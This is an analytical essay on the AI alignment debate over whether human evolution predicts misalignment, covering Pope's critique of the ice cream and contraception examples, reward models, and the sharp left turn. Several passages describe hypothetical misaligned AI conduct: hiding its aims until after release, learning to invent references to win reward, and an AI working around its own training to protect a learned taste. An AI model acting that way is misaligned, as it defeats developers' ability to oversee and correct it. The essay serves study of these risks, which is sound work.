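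Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a mind pursuing genetic fitness directly would have to do more reasoning as it acts. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip this calculation because selection has already made pain unpleasant.

The computation needed to pursue a goal directly could affect what an AI learns even if it had a perfect concept of what its developers wanted. For example, a customer-service chatbot could try to work out what would leave each customer better off, or it could aim for a quick thank-you. If the two nearly always coincide in training, the simpler aim might score just as well with less computation. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training that proceeds by small improvements to produce models that pursue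 a proxy before any that pursue the full objective, because pursuing the full objective takes extra machinery to relate the proxy to it. Humans ended up with proxies partly because they lacked a concept of genetic fitness, but an AI that has the relevant concept could still end up with them for these other reasons.

### Feedback that comes too late

Pope pointed out that differences in inclusive genetic fitness take years or generations to show, so even a person who understood fitness would have had trouble learning from experience to pursue it.

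*Thou Art Godshatter* illustrates the delay between behaviour and reproduction with one example. An animal eats sugary apples in autumn, stores the energy as fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal brain could learn to eat apples by waiting for the young to arrive. The taste of the apple rewards the animal immediately, so it only has to learn how to get more apples.

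Pope adds that any learning system has difficulty acting coherently over long periods, even apart from the lack of feedback. An AI whose goal concerned the distant future would have the same difficulty. Developers could reward intermediate steps, much as taste rewards eating, but they would again be training the AI on a proxy.

### What a language model already knows

Developers usually train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing before they reward it for behaving as an assistant. To predict how a quarrel between friends will continue, it helps to know what a promise is and why someone would resent a broken one. The model therefore has some concept of honesty or kindness by the time the rewards begin, whereas our ancestors never had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF).

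Pope makes this comparison in the comments under So8res's post. He expects AIs to have a conception of human values during training. This matters on Turner's account of reward, because a model that thinks about honesty just before it receives a reward could come to value honesty. The argument is weaker for an AI trained only by trial and error in a simulated world, because it might never form the relevant concepts.

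The order of events also matters to Pope's case. Someone who first reads about IGF at twenty already has two decades of attachments to people, food and pastimes. Learning a new concept at that age does not repeat the childhood in which those attachments formed.

### Descendants, family and status

James Payor, who had defended the comparison with evolution against Pope's point about direct updates, also disputed the claim about concepts. He thought ancestral humans probably had some sense of "multitude of my descendants" or "power of my family", and said he valued some of these things himself.

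Pope accepted that our ancestors had concepts related to IGF but thought the differences mattered a great deal. For example, a man can want a large, powerful family without wanting to donate as much sperm as possible to strangers. Pope also thought it no coincidence that people are more likely to value the concepts their ancestors could grasp than IGF itself. Payor's examples partly support him, since they suggest that people can come to value an abstract thing if they have a concept of it.

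Another commenter under the post, cubefox, raised a harder problem for Pope. Most couples in rich countries could have more than five children, but they have fewer than 1.5 on average. Ancestral humans certainly had the concept of a child, so selection could have given people a strong desire for as many children as possible, but it mostly did not.

A missing concept cannot explain why the desire for many children is so weak. More likely, people who enjoyed sex and cared for their babies usually had families anyway, so also wanting ten children would have made little difference before contraception. This explanation helps Soares and Yudkowsky's case, because it means that selection produced drives that worked well enough at the time, even when drives that more closely matched reproductive success were possible.

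Eli Tyre raised a different challenge in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024), arguing that selection had instilled the desire for social status remarkably well. People learn what counts as prestigious in their own culture, and some spend decades seeking status through careers that have no counterpart in the ancestral environment.

Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. He wanted to refute the idea that evolution can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweetness. He contrasted status with male sexual preferences. Men are attracted to visible signs of youth and health, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. The desire for status isn't tied to a comparable list of sights and sounds, since people seek prestige even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's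 face.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward systems to learn about AI, thought sensory evidence was involved indirectly. In his account, a person feels rewarded when someone else, especially a friend or idol, has a positive feeling about them. This reward begins with face-to-face contact and spreads to situations with a similar meaning, such as a compliment online. He wrote that the mechanism works for certain social goals but could not make people value an arbitrary concept like inclusive genetic fitness (IGF).

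It is also unclear how precisely "status" defines a target. Tyre wondered whether people call something "status" only because humans turned out to seek it. If so, what humans seek would match the target by definition. One reader noted that grooming marks status in some primates, but learning this had not made the reader seek more grooming. Byrnes thought that a drive for approval could in future diverge from the pursuit of ordinary status, for example if people became addicted to flattering digital companions.

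The human desire for status is good evidence that abstractness alone does not prevent evolution from instilling a goal. It is weaker evidence that evolution could have instilled the goal of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), because children get daily feedback on their status from other people's approval but no similar feedback on their fitness.

### The exchange between Dai and Belrose

In a discussion of Pope's argument, the AI researcher Nora Belrose suggested that the outer objective of human learning is hard to pin down. She thought that, to the extent that it can be stated, it is to learn whatever contributed to inclusive genetic fitness in the ancestral environment. That would include cooperation, sex and a fear of death, and by that standard people seem fairly well aligned.

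Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, was more pessimistic. He thought evolution had to use imperfect proxies probably because IGF itself was too hard to instil. Evolution had found targets that were both "easy enough" and "good enough", at least until processed food and birth control appeared. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, and a failed attempt carried little risk of a global catastrophe.

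Belrose replied that inclusive genetic fitness is an unusually difficult goal for any agent because it gives so little feedback within a lifetime. People get frequent feedback about food, love and revenge, so it is easy to make an intelligent creature pursue them fairly reliably. She expected evolution to favor values that are easy to learn, and concluded that the human case suggests alignment should be easy.

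Evolution could keep any drives that brains learned easily, as long as those drives led to enough descendants. Its success with them does not show that a goal developers choose in advance will also be easy to learn. Developers could follow Dai's lesson and aim for something simpler than the whole of human values, but they would still have to know that the simpler goal was good enough. They can make many attempts with weak systems, but they might not get a second attempt with a sufficiently powerful one, because a mistake could kill everyone.

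Dai then asked how Belrose would explain people with very long-range goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, cares about the enormous value that could be lost if humanity delays settling space, though nobody gets regular feedback about that. Belrose answered that such goals come from culture, which took thousands of years to develop even the idea of a long future that people might influence. She thought AI developers were better placed than evolution to instil such goals, because they can train systems to imitate the human thinking that leads to them.

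Her answer makes Bostrom's case less of a problem for her view, but it also shows that a person's goals can extend far beyond the rewards that shaped them. An AI that learned to reason as people do could reason its way to a concern for future generations, or to conclusions its developers never wanted.

Dai also questioned Pope's statement that people usually value things that are easy to form concepts of. Dai values philosophy and doing what is right, but professional philosophers still argue about what these are. He asked how developers could make sure an AI learned to value the right version among many competing ones.

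Human text doesn't settle this, since it contains the competing versions. A model can learn to predict accurately what a utilitarian and a follower of Kant would each call right without learning which of them Dai would accept after further thought. Training it to imitate how people argue, as Belrose suggested for long-range goals, would avoid the need for a finished definition, but it might also teach the model their mistakes in reasoning.

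### Complexity depends on the learner

Soares, posting as So8res, writes that human values are much more complex and fragile than inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), and therefore much trickier to transmit. This is a reason to expect AI developers to have a harder task than evolution did, since an outer process that could not instil even a simple criterion should have less chance with a complicated one.

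Turner replied that a goal's complexity probably depends on the learning process and the solutions it favours. Inclusive genetic fitness can be stated in a sentence, but only to someone who already knows about genes, relatedness and populations. Human values would take volumes to write down, yet ordinary children acquire them. Turner took this as evidence that at least one kind of learner can form such values easily.

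By a rough calculation, if a network already represented a million separate concepts, 20 bits of information would be enough to single out any one of them, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. Defining the same concept from nothing might take millions of bits. On this view, if an AI already has a concept of honesty, training only needs to connect its motivation to that concept.

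But the same calculation applies to every neighbouring concept. The model may also represent "what a human reviewer will believe" and "what an honest person would say in public", and each would also take 20 bits to specify. Prior knowledge reduces the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, but not below the number needed for these alternatives. Turner's evidence is also limited to human brains and their reward circuitry, and a language model has a different architecture and receives different rewards.

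### Having a concept and valuing it

People today can understand inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), but almost none of them adopt it as their goal. Soares makes this point by comparing people with apes. *Thou Art Godshatter* made a similar observation in 2007, that people learn about evolution and see no fun in thinking about fitness all day.

Soares's example shows that understanding a goal is not enough to make a mind value it. Pope can accept that, because his theory predicts little change when a person learns a concept after their values have formed. The human case therefore does not show what would have happened if children had understood IGF from an early age and been rewarded for pursuing it. The example defeats the hope that an AI will adopt its developers' goals simply because it comes to understand them, but leaves open the possibility that training can instil those goals in an AI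 that understands them from the start.

That hope also requires rewards to attach the AI's motivation to the intended concept rather than to another one that earned the same rewards. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The training process rewards only the light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will behave identically, although both may understand what a lamp is. The delay offers a clue to the intended goal, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training might still produce an agent that values pressing the button.

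Pope's argument explains why selection had almost no chance of producing people who pursue IGF. This removes one reason to expect the same failure in AI, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect that an AI will value the lamp. Soares similarly argues that language models' good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. A correct answer shows that the model can represent what people consider right. Testing whether it also cares would require a situation where doing right and earning approval call for different actions, and where the model doesn't expect anyone to check.

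## Whether modern life is a new test or a new round of training

The third premise of the argument from evolution is that the gap between human wants and reproductive success became visible once people's abilities and surroundings changed. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a distribution shift, in which selection shaped a creature under one set of conditions and its real wants became apparent under new ones. Pope thinks this misdescribes the change, because every brain starts learning afresh. People who grow up in a city learn their wants there, not in the ancestral environment.

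### Ice cream, step by step

On the Bankless podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky returned to the ice cream example from his 2007 essay. He said that people were built to want "strawberries, honey, a gazelle that you killed and cooked", but that ice cream suits their taste buds better than any of the foods that shaped them. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope responds by tracing how a particular person comes to like it:

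1. Ancestors who happened to eat food high in sugar, fat or salt tended to have more children.
2. Selection therefore favoured reward circuitry that made people look for such food.
3. People today inherit circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt, though the strength of the response depends on how full they are, their mood and other things.
4. A modern child eats ice cream, and the circuits fire.
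5. The reward makes the child more inclined to seek out ice cream in future, which is what we call a food preference.
6. People pay for food they have learned to want, so companies develop products that trigger the circuits strongly.

Selection appears only in the first three steps. The child's liking for ice cream forms at step 5, through experience. Pope adds in the comments that anyone with a record of the child's actions and rewards could have predicted this liking, because in that record, reward would follow ice cream. He therefore does not regard it as misgeneralization in the machine learning sense.

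### One system or two

After reading the first comments, Pope added a passage headed "Why evolution is not like AI training". He begins with how an AI will generalize from its training, the question that matters most to alignment researchers. For example, they want to know whether a system that learned to behave well under supervision will still do so when nobody can supervise it.

A company might train a chatbot on polite emails and then let it reply to posts on an angry forum. Its replies show how its training generalizes. But if the company instead takes an untrained copy of the network and trains it on the forum, rewarding insults that attract attention, the copy's rudeness is very weak evidence of how the original chatbot would behave there.

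Pope argues that the change from ancestral to modern life resembles a new round of training rather than a new test. Genes do not carry what parents have learned, so each generation has to learn for itself. A hunter who loved gazelle and an office worker who loves ice cream are therefore two learners with similar starting designs and different experiences. If the hunter was rewarded for pursuing gazelle and the office worker for pursuing ice cream, it is no surprise that their tastes differ.

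Pope adds that two systems trained on different data will usually differ more in their behaviour than one system does when it meets both kinds of data. He gives no measurements for this claim, but it is plausible because the second system never had the first one's experiences. If he is right, treating human history as the training of a single system makes AI look less predictable than it is. He thinks the only lesson of the corrected ice cream story is that rewarding a learner for something makes it do similar things later.

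One reader objected that skills and values also pass from parents to children, so evolution acts on genes and culture together. Pope replied that he meant biological evolution, and that cultural evolution would not have inclusive genetic fitness as its outer objective. Culture does make the two human cases less separate than two chatbots with no data in common, since modern children still hear very old stories and rules. But each child's brain is new and has to learn from them.

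People never stop learning, which is a harder problem for Pope's division. He says that a human life contains no test environment, only training that continues until death. A woman might first taste ice cream at forty, after moving to a country where shops sell it. Her pleasure at the first spoonful can't be due to earlier rewards from ice cream, so it shows how a brain that formed elsewhere responds to something new. If she then buys it every day for a year, learning explains much of that habit. Developers can separate these effects in a language model by fixing its weights before giving it anything unfamiliar, but nobody can stop a person's brain from changing.

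### What selection trained

Another reader thought Pope had focused on the wrong part of the person. This reader located a person's core values in the parts of the brain that evaluate experiences, and regarded most of what people learn as strategies for satisfying those parts. On this view, the ice cream example was meant to illustrate a mismatch between humans and evolution, not to show that people draw the wrong lesson from their own rewards. Someone who enjoyed licking cold things and then licked a frozen metal pole would be making that second kind of mistake.

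This suggests a way to reconcile the two descriptions. Selection shaped the reward circuitry on ancestral foods, which did not include ice cream, and the circuitry has probably changed little since then. Ice cream is therefore a test of the circuitry, but it is also part of the training of the person who eats it.

Pope accepts that modern people do not fulfil whatever "intent" one might read into their reward circuitry, but he doubts that this matters for AI, since developers choose the data and rewards. He also distinguishes bad behaviour that developers train directly, by rewarding it or giving the AI examples to imitate, from bad behaviour that arises without direct training. In the second case, an AI might hide its aims until after its release, combine harmless skills into a harmful act, or rely on a pattern that happened to hold in its training data.

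A child comes to love ice cream through direct reward, then keeps doing what was rewarded. Pope says that most misalignment scenarios worth much thought instead involve an AI that behaves well during training and badly afterwards.

A reader who debated this with him at length agreed that inner alignment has not failed when an agent does what it is rewarded for. But the reader called this a failure of outer alignment and expected developers to cause such failures often. Developers might reward something simple because the right thing is hard to specify, or train broad abilities without realizing that they also need to suppress some of them.

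That concession matters because Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* presents the human case as a failure of inner alignment, which a better training target would not fix. If a child likes ice cream because the reward was wrong, a better reward would fix the problem. The example is then a reason to choose rewards carefully, but much weaker evidence that minds depart from whatever target their developers choose.

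Yudkowsky also guessed on the podcast what an AI's equivalent of ice cream might be. A model trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that meet its definition of a human, were never in its training data and are much easier to predict than real people. He called this a "very unreliable wild guess". That preference would be a real failure to generalize, because the model would never have received a reward for producing such things.

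Pope thinks it unlikely that language models would try to make their training data easier to predict, because they predict text without having prediction as a goal. He reports that when a prompt tells a model it can influence its future training data, it chooses texts as the character in the prompt would, rather than simply picking the most predictable ones. He adds that human brains constantly predict what they will see next, yet people do not sit in dark rooms to make the task easier.

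He later admitted that he had overstated the human comparison, since the brain may reward some internal signals related to predictability. A reader also observed that Yudkowsky had guessed a model would like things that are easy to predict, not that it would love prediction itself. A closer human parallel would be a liking for predictable sights, which another reader suggested might explain why people enjoy regular patterns in art.

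### "Don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions"

Pope concludes from the ice cream story that the practical lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". If eating ice cream brought no reward, no preference for it would form. He adds that this may not be easy, because current methods often use learned reward functions, and their creators do not know exactly what those functions reward. Pope disagrees with Yudkowsky's suggestion that such failures may require an alternative to gradient descent. He thinks the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning already explains them.

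To build a learned reward function, developers usually have people rate some of an AI's answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They use its predictions as rewards for far more answers than people could read. The reward model plays much the same role for the AI in training as reward circuitry does for a child.

A reward model can also go wrong in much the same way. Suppose raters prefer answers with references, and every answer they see has at most five references, all of them real. The reward model learns to add one point for each reference. During further training, the AI writes an answer with thirty invented references and receives thirty points, so it learns to invent references. For the AI, this is ordinary training, as Pope describes. But the answer was unlike anything in the reward model's own training data, and the reward model scored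 it too highly. Pope's caveat therefore makes the evolutionary example relevant again, as a warning about reward models.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a similar arrangement in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and their judgments would provide the rewards for more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces".

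Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work but does not accept the objection as proof that it would fail. What an AI learns depends on which rewards it actually receives and what it was thinking just before each one. If it never made a molecular smiley face in training, it was never rewarded for making one. Pope's claim would need testing, though, because an AI might still work out that such faces would satisfy something it had learned to want.

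Developers can correct a reward model once they notice a mistake. Pope writes that they can also train an AI directly on answers that people have rated, and that a reward model provides many more ratings but with some inaccuracy. In the example with the references, a rater who looked them up would give the answer a low score. Retraining the reward model on such scores could remove the reward for inventing references.

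One of Pope's readers pointed to a mistake that ChatGPT no longer seemed to make. An early version had said it would rather let all of humanity die than utter a racial slur, but later it gave a sensible answer and explained its reasons. The reader credited careful data selection, feedback and continuous monitoring, and asked why an AI's grasp of ethics should suddenly get worse as it became more capable. But feedback could correct this answer only because it was plainly wrong.

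Other readers asked how the remedy would work when nobody recognizes the bad action. One asked what system would detect that the reward for eating ice cream was a mistake and override it, and how anyone would have trained that system. When another asked whether Pope was just telling developers to use the true reward function, he answered that he was not proposing anything, only arguing that the ice cream example does not illustrate a failure of reinforcement learning that matters for alignment.

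Pope also said that developers understand an AI's rewards better than biologists understand the brain's, because they can look at the reward counter during training. The reader he was answering pointed out that we can call an addiction to ice cream bad only because we understand nutrition, and that even in nutrition subtle errors have done serious harm. The reader asked whether we understand morality any better. In the example above, the counter would show thirty points but not that the references were fake.

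Withholding one reward may also leave the underlying appetite in place. One critic observed that someone who got no reward from ice cream would eat chocolate instead. To prevent such substitutions, a designer would have to realize in advance that a liking for berries, milk and honey leads to ice cream, and that the brain's reward system makes people vulnerable to cocaine. Another critic added that an AI may discover a bad action only after its release, in a world unlike its training, so developers would have no chance to withhold the reward beforehand.

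Someone replied that people assign some value to everything new they meet, and that liking ice cream is not in itself a sign of failure. Natural selection may not even act against it. One commenter noted that obesity usually makes people very ill only after they have had children. Another thought that machine learning practitioners would have predicted that people would like ice cream, but might not have predicted such a mild failure, since people don't eat ice cream until they die.

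Pope is hopeful that trained models can extend incomplete instructions sensibly. He cites research on the language model RoBERTa, which at first relied on shortcuts when learning a task from a limited set of examples but, with more initial training on text, came to rely mainly on the linguistic patterns the task was about. A reward model built on a network with enough prior training might likewise give invented references a low score before any rater had flagged one. However, the RoBERTa result concerns grammar and wording, and does not show that a model will extend moral instructions equally well.

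If developers cannot recognize every harmful reward, the AI might help. A supporter of shard theory suggested training an AI that has a good core of human values and avoids experiences likely to damage those values. People can avoid addictive drugs in this way without understanding their own reward circuitry in detail. A critic replied that identifying the right values and the damaging experiences would already solve the alignment problem, and that the AI's judgment would also have to stay reliable as its abilities grew.

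The same kind of self-protection could work against the developers. The commenter who mentioned the metal pole imagined a language model that discovers a taste for "digital ice cream" and realizes that further training would weaken that taste. Humans cannot easily remove their reward circuits, but an AI that is good at software engineering might find a way around its training. Teaching an AI to protect its values therefore makes it safer only if those values are already good.

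### A lifetime as one prompt

The reader who debated Pope at length compared a language model's work on one prompt to a human lifetime. This reader counted natural selection over many generations as training, along with learning within a lifetime. Our ancestors' lives affect us only through how they shaped the way we process experience, just as a model's past training affects its work on a prompt only through the weights that training produced.

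The two comparisons match the human case to AI at different levels:

| Human case | Pope's comparison | The reader's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Researchers revise the training code | Training sets the model's weights |
| Learning in one lifetime | Training sets the model's weights | The model learns from its prompt |
| Growing up in modern conditions | Developers train a new copy on different data | A trained model meets an unfamiliar prompt |

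The reader suspected that learning from a prompt involves something like gradient descent inside the model, outside the operators' control. Operators can change this process only by training the model further, much as a breeder could raise more generations in a chosen environment. On this comparison, modern life corresponds to a new test of a trained system, and the third premise applies to AI again.

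The proportions are very different, however. In an earlier debate that Pope quotes, Yudkowsky estimated that humans have 7.5 megabytes of data learned by evolution and "some terabytes" of data from their own lives. The full genome is much larger than 7.5 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B has almost the reverse proportions, with 810 gigabytes of weights and a longest prompt of 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text), or about half a megabyte. Even a million tokens would hold only about four megabytes.

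People therefore learn most of what they know during their own lives, while such a model gets most of its knowledge from training. The reader noticed this reversal and thought it probably made alignment harder, because a model's knowledge of the world and whatever serves as its rewards are mixed in the same weights. But the reversal also lets developers influence most of what the model learns, which evolution could not do with people.

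Pope's account of ice cream also depends on a reward that changes the brain. A model processing a prompt usually receives no such reward, and its weights do not change. Systems that learn during long tasks are more like humans in this respect, but an ordinary chatbot conversation is a poor analogy for growing up.

Yudkowsky's comments under *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* show that he had a similar comparison in mind. He first wrote that the essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest part. He also wondered why Pope had responded to a simplified podcast conversation instead of the more detailed arguments available.

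Pope pointed Yudkowsky to the passage on self-improvement, and Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, does not get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope thanked him and corrected the essay. It had not occurred to Pope that anyone would compare a person's lifelong learning with a single run of a finished model, though he later saw that the comparison fitted some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing, including the passage about megabytes and terabytes.

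Pope still thought the clarified point was wrong. He said developers could program a model to keep learning while people use it, but this would cost more and let malicious users corrupt what it learns. He also noted that models already learn from their prompts to some extent, for example when they write a plan for a programming task and then use it to do the task better.

In his third comment, Yudkowsky again expressed surprise that anyone would engage with an unrehearsed podcast for a general audience. He suggested choosing one item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope replied that he had already done this in an August 2022 essay, where he quoted and answered point 16, on human evolution. In seven months, that essay had received less than 5% of the comments that the new one attracted in a day.

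None of Yudkowsky's three comments discusses ice cream or the claim that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs. His clarification helps explain why the two men talked past each other, since he compared a human life to a single run of a model and Pope compared it to training. It also counts against applying the reader's comparison to the models of 2023, because if GPT-4 did not get smarter as it ran, it had no close equivalent of the learning that makes a human life so important.

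### Contraception under both descriptions

The two descriptions also explain contraception differently. If modern life is a test, contraception stopped the old drives from producing children, which was why selection had favoured those drives. If it is a new round of training, a woman who grows up today learns what she wants in a world where pregnancy is largely a choice. She sees small families around her and finds study, work and friendship rewarding. Her great-grandmother learned from different experiences, so it is not surprising if they want different numbers of children.

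Contraception fits Pope's account less neatly than ice cream does, because people can want it without first being rewarded for using it. A woman who wants sex but not pregnancy may decide to use contraception as soon as she understands what it does, and the people who invented it must have wanted it before anyone could try it. In both cases, people apply wants they have already learned to a new option.

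Pope could reply that ordinary life had already rewarded sex and taught people that an unwanted pregnancy can be a burden. The woman's wants have not changed, and contraception helps her satisfy them. This is a fair description of her decision, but it also fits the pessimists' account, in which a mind keeps its wants and a new ability lets it satisfy them without serving the outer objective.

Evidence about people who were already adults when the contraceptive pill arrived would help to distinguish a new test from new training. American regulators approved the first pill in 1960, so a woman who was thirty that year had formed most of her wants without it. If women like her soon had fewer children than earlier women did at the same age, but still said they wanted the same number, that would be evidence of a test. If births fell mainly among women who grew up later and wanted fewer children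 from the start, new training would be the better explanation.

Both effects could occur together. Imagine a country where women want three children on average but have five. The pill arrives, and women who are already adults have three. Their daughters grow up wanting two and have two. The average has fallen by three, two because the pill let women have the number they already wanted and one because their daughters wanted fewer. Real figures would be harder to interpret, because incomes, schooling and infant deaths may change at the same time, and people had ways of limiting their families before the pill.

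Migration offers another comparison. Adults who move to a place with easy access to contraception formed their wants elsewhere, while children born after the move form theirs there. If the parents' behaviour changes quickly but their stated wishes do not, access to contraception is the likely cause. If only the children want smaller families, their upbringing is a better explanation. Nobody in the discussion under Pope's essay cited figures of either kind.

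AI developers can make this comparison much more cleanly. They can fix a trained model's weights, give it an option it lacked in training and record what it does. They can also train a new copy that has the option from the start. If only the new copy misuses the option, the cause is what training rewarded, and Pope's remedy applies. If the original model misuses it at once, developers could not have prevented this by withholding rewards for the act during training, because the act was not yet possible.

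## Whether the human leap in capability carries over to AI

If developers give a trained AI a new option and dislike how it uses it, they need time to retrain it. Soares expects them to have very little, because he predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point outpace its training and that its good behaviour will not keep up. He cites human history as a precedent for both the rapid gain in ability and the failure of good behaviour to keep up. People made stone tools for tens of thousands of years and then, with much the same brains, reached the Moon. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope accepts that human abilities leapt forward, but he attributes the leap to a feature of evolution that AI training does not share.

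### Learning that outlives the learner

A brain learns far faster than a species evolves, but Pope argues that in most species this learning does not build up across generations, because genes do not carry it.

Humans pass part of what they learn to their children through culture, so the children start with better material and can add to it. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train one network on the outputs of another.

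He estimates the effect with numbers he considers conservative. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, it makes roughly 1.2 billion updates. Selection changes the gene pool once in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, the result is

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 120,000

Culture therefore advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation counts one brain update as equal to one step of selection, but Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more.

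In Pope's account, individual brains gradually became better at learning as they grew larger and more efficient. This mattered little until what people learned could accumulate across generations. Pope thinks this accumulation explains the whole human leap, and he sees no reason to expect sudden leaps from learning systems in general.

### Kulveit's doubts about the history

In 2023, after the essay had won its Open Philanthropy prize, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit called its version of evolutionary history speculative at best. Animals have many ways of passing on more than genes. Parents teach, the young imitate them, mothers pass on useful microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave dams for their offspring. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform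 it. Kulveit regards this as a massive commitment of neurons to imitation. If evolution got around the genetic bottleneck so often, it would be odd for an enormous gain from doing so to remain untouched until humans came along.

A commenter thought these channels were far too weak to count against Pope. Beavers leave their young a dam, but the commenter knew of no evidence that the young learn to reproduce it. Mirror neurons let a monkey copy an action without learning why it works, which it would need to know to improve the technique. The commenter suggested a small correction to Pope's claim, that other animals hand down some of what they learn but do not improve it from one generation to the next.

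On Twitter, an objector argued that many species accumulate some learning without a leap in capability like the human one, so humans must have crossed a threshold that Pope had not explained. Pope disputed the claim about other species, but his own arithmetic makes the objection harder to dismiss. It implies that culture would keep pace with genes if only about one part in a billion of each generation's learning survived, and any animal that learns a useful skill from its mother probably exceeds that.

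A simple model shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each generation discovers n useful things for itself and hands down a share s of everything it knows, including what it inherited. The inherited stock then settles at

sn / (1 − s)

If s is 0.5, the stock settles at n, one generation's worth of discoveries. It settles at 9n if s is 0.9 and at 99n if s is 0.99, and it grows without limit only if nothing is lost. A species could therefore get steadily better at teaching for a very long time while its stock grew little, and then gain enormously from the last small improvements. Pope's one part in 10,000 describes how much new learning enters the stock, but judging by this model, how much stays there matters at least as much.

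Kulveit prefers to see culture as a second evolutionary process, which runs across many brains at once and continues after they die. This process produced the use of fire, symbolic language and trade, each of which could have been a large part of the leap. He also warns against inferring the leap's cause from what makes humans unusual now. Genes have been adapting to culture for around ten thousand generations, so the human talent for absorbing knowledge may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas differ from wolves in being loyal and harmless, but it would be a mistake to infer that their ancestors became chihuahuas because they already had the potential for those traits.

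Kulveit adds a fantasy example in which any human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The ancestors may have long had the capacity to pass on 128 bits without having found the right ones. The leap would then come from a lucky discovery, with no gradual increase in that capacity beforehand. Kulveit does not claim that this happened, only that nobody knows enough about the origin of culture to rule out something like it, in evolution or in AI. This undermines Pope's confidence that the mechanism is known, but it gives Soares no positive evidence either, because a leap of unknown cause is a poor guide to whether there will be another.

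### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons evolution did:

1. Deliberately build an inner learning system whose own training signal contains nothing about human values or objectives.
2. Give that inner system billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

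In the human case, the inner system is the brain. It learns from its reward circuitry and prediction errors, neither of which is defined in terms of inclusive genetic fitness. The 1.2 billion updates account for the difference in power between the brain's learning and evolution, and evolution doesn't stop a person from learning something that will reduce their number of descendants. Pope thinks no sensible developer, even one who cared only about capabilities, would copy this arrangement, because it wastes so much computing power.

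He supports this with research on systems that learn at two levels. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an outer level of learning trains a network so that a short burst of inner learning adapts it to a new task. The method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learning than on the outer, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning. Pope also doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

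In his view, AI developers have already made the change that culture made for humans. They put most of their computing power into one large network that keeps what it learns, whereas evolution worked through millions of small learners, each of which lost what it had learned when it died.

Each new AI model still starts training from scratch, as a newborn brain does. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before, so reusing the computation spent on older models would save little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of the newest model's total. Saving all of that would speed up progress, but not by a factor of 100,000.

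Kulveit was not convinced that AI training wastes so little. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4 and then asking about it in a new conversation. The model would not remember it, though a person would. This is the kind of loss Pope describes in animals, because what the system learns then vanishes. Pope's argument depends on the size of such losses, and he thinks it implausible that AI research has a hidden reserve anywhere near a billion times larger than what it already uses.

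An AI would have to meet these conditions to repeat the human leap in capability the way humans made it, but the conditions don't rule out a leap for some other reason.

### Very long chains of reasoning

The reader quoted these three conditions before asking whether long chains of reasoning had revived the comparison with evolution. The reader thought that extremely long chains on hard problems pretty much met the conditions.

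The condition about values fits best. If a model is rewarded only for right answers to mathematics problems, the reward doesn't cover how to treat people, though the model already has some representation of human values from earlier training.

The condition about power fits much less well. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning between weight updates. That is about 12,000 times fewer steps than Pope's 1.2 billion. Pope advises anyone who fears having accidentally built an evolution-style inner optimizer to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer process does. A chain of reasoning adds to the text the model works from but doesn't update any parameters.

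If developers let models reason in forms that nobody can read, a long chain of reasoning would resemble a human life more closely, in that nobody would oversee it. It would still lack the disparity in learning power that Pope uses to explain the human leap in capability.

### Two routes to fast progress

Pope does not rule out a rapid takeoff. He accepts that AIs might contribute to AI capabilities research, which would help produce better AIs that contribute more. He expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AIs contribute more than humans do. An AI might also seek out new training data that gives it useful abilities. For example, it could run biological experiments very quickly, learn from each result, and far surpass human bioengineers.

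One commenter thought AIs would be using the same mechanisms as humans, since AIs that improve AI training resemble people who work out better ways to teach, and AIs that look for new data resemble people who write textbooks for their children. Pope agrees that they are vaguely similar but expects a smaller jump, because neither route would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

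He also expects the progress to be less general. In his view, humans became good at so many things because generations of inquiry, part of which we call science, expanded what each child could learn from, not because of a small change to the brain. An AI that gathers biological data should therefore get better at biology, but it would need data about politics to master politics as well. This conflicts with Soares's picture of a general competence that a system acquires once and then applies everywhere.

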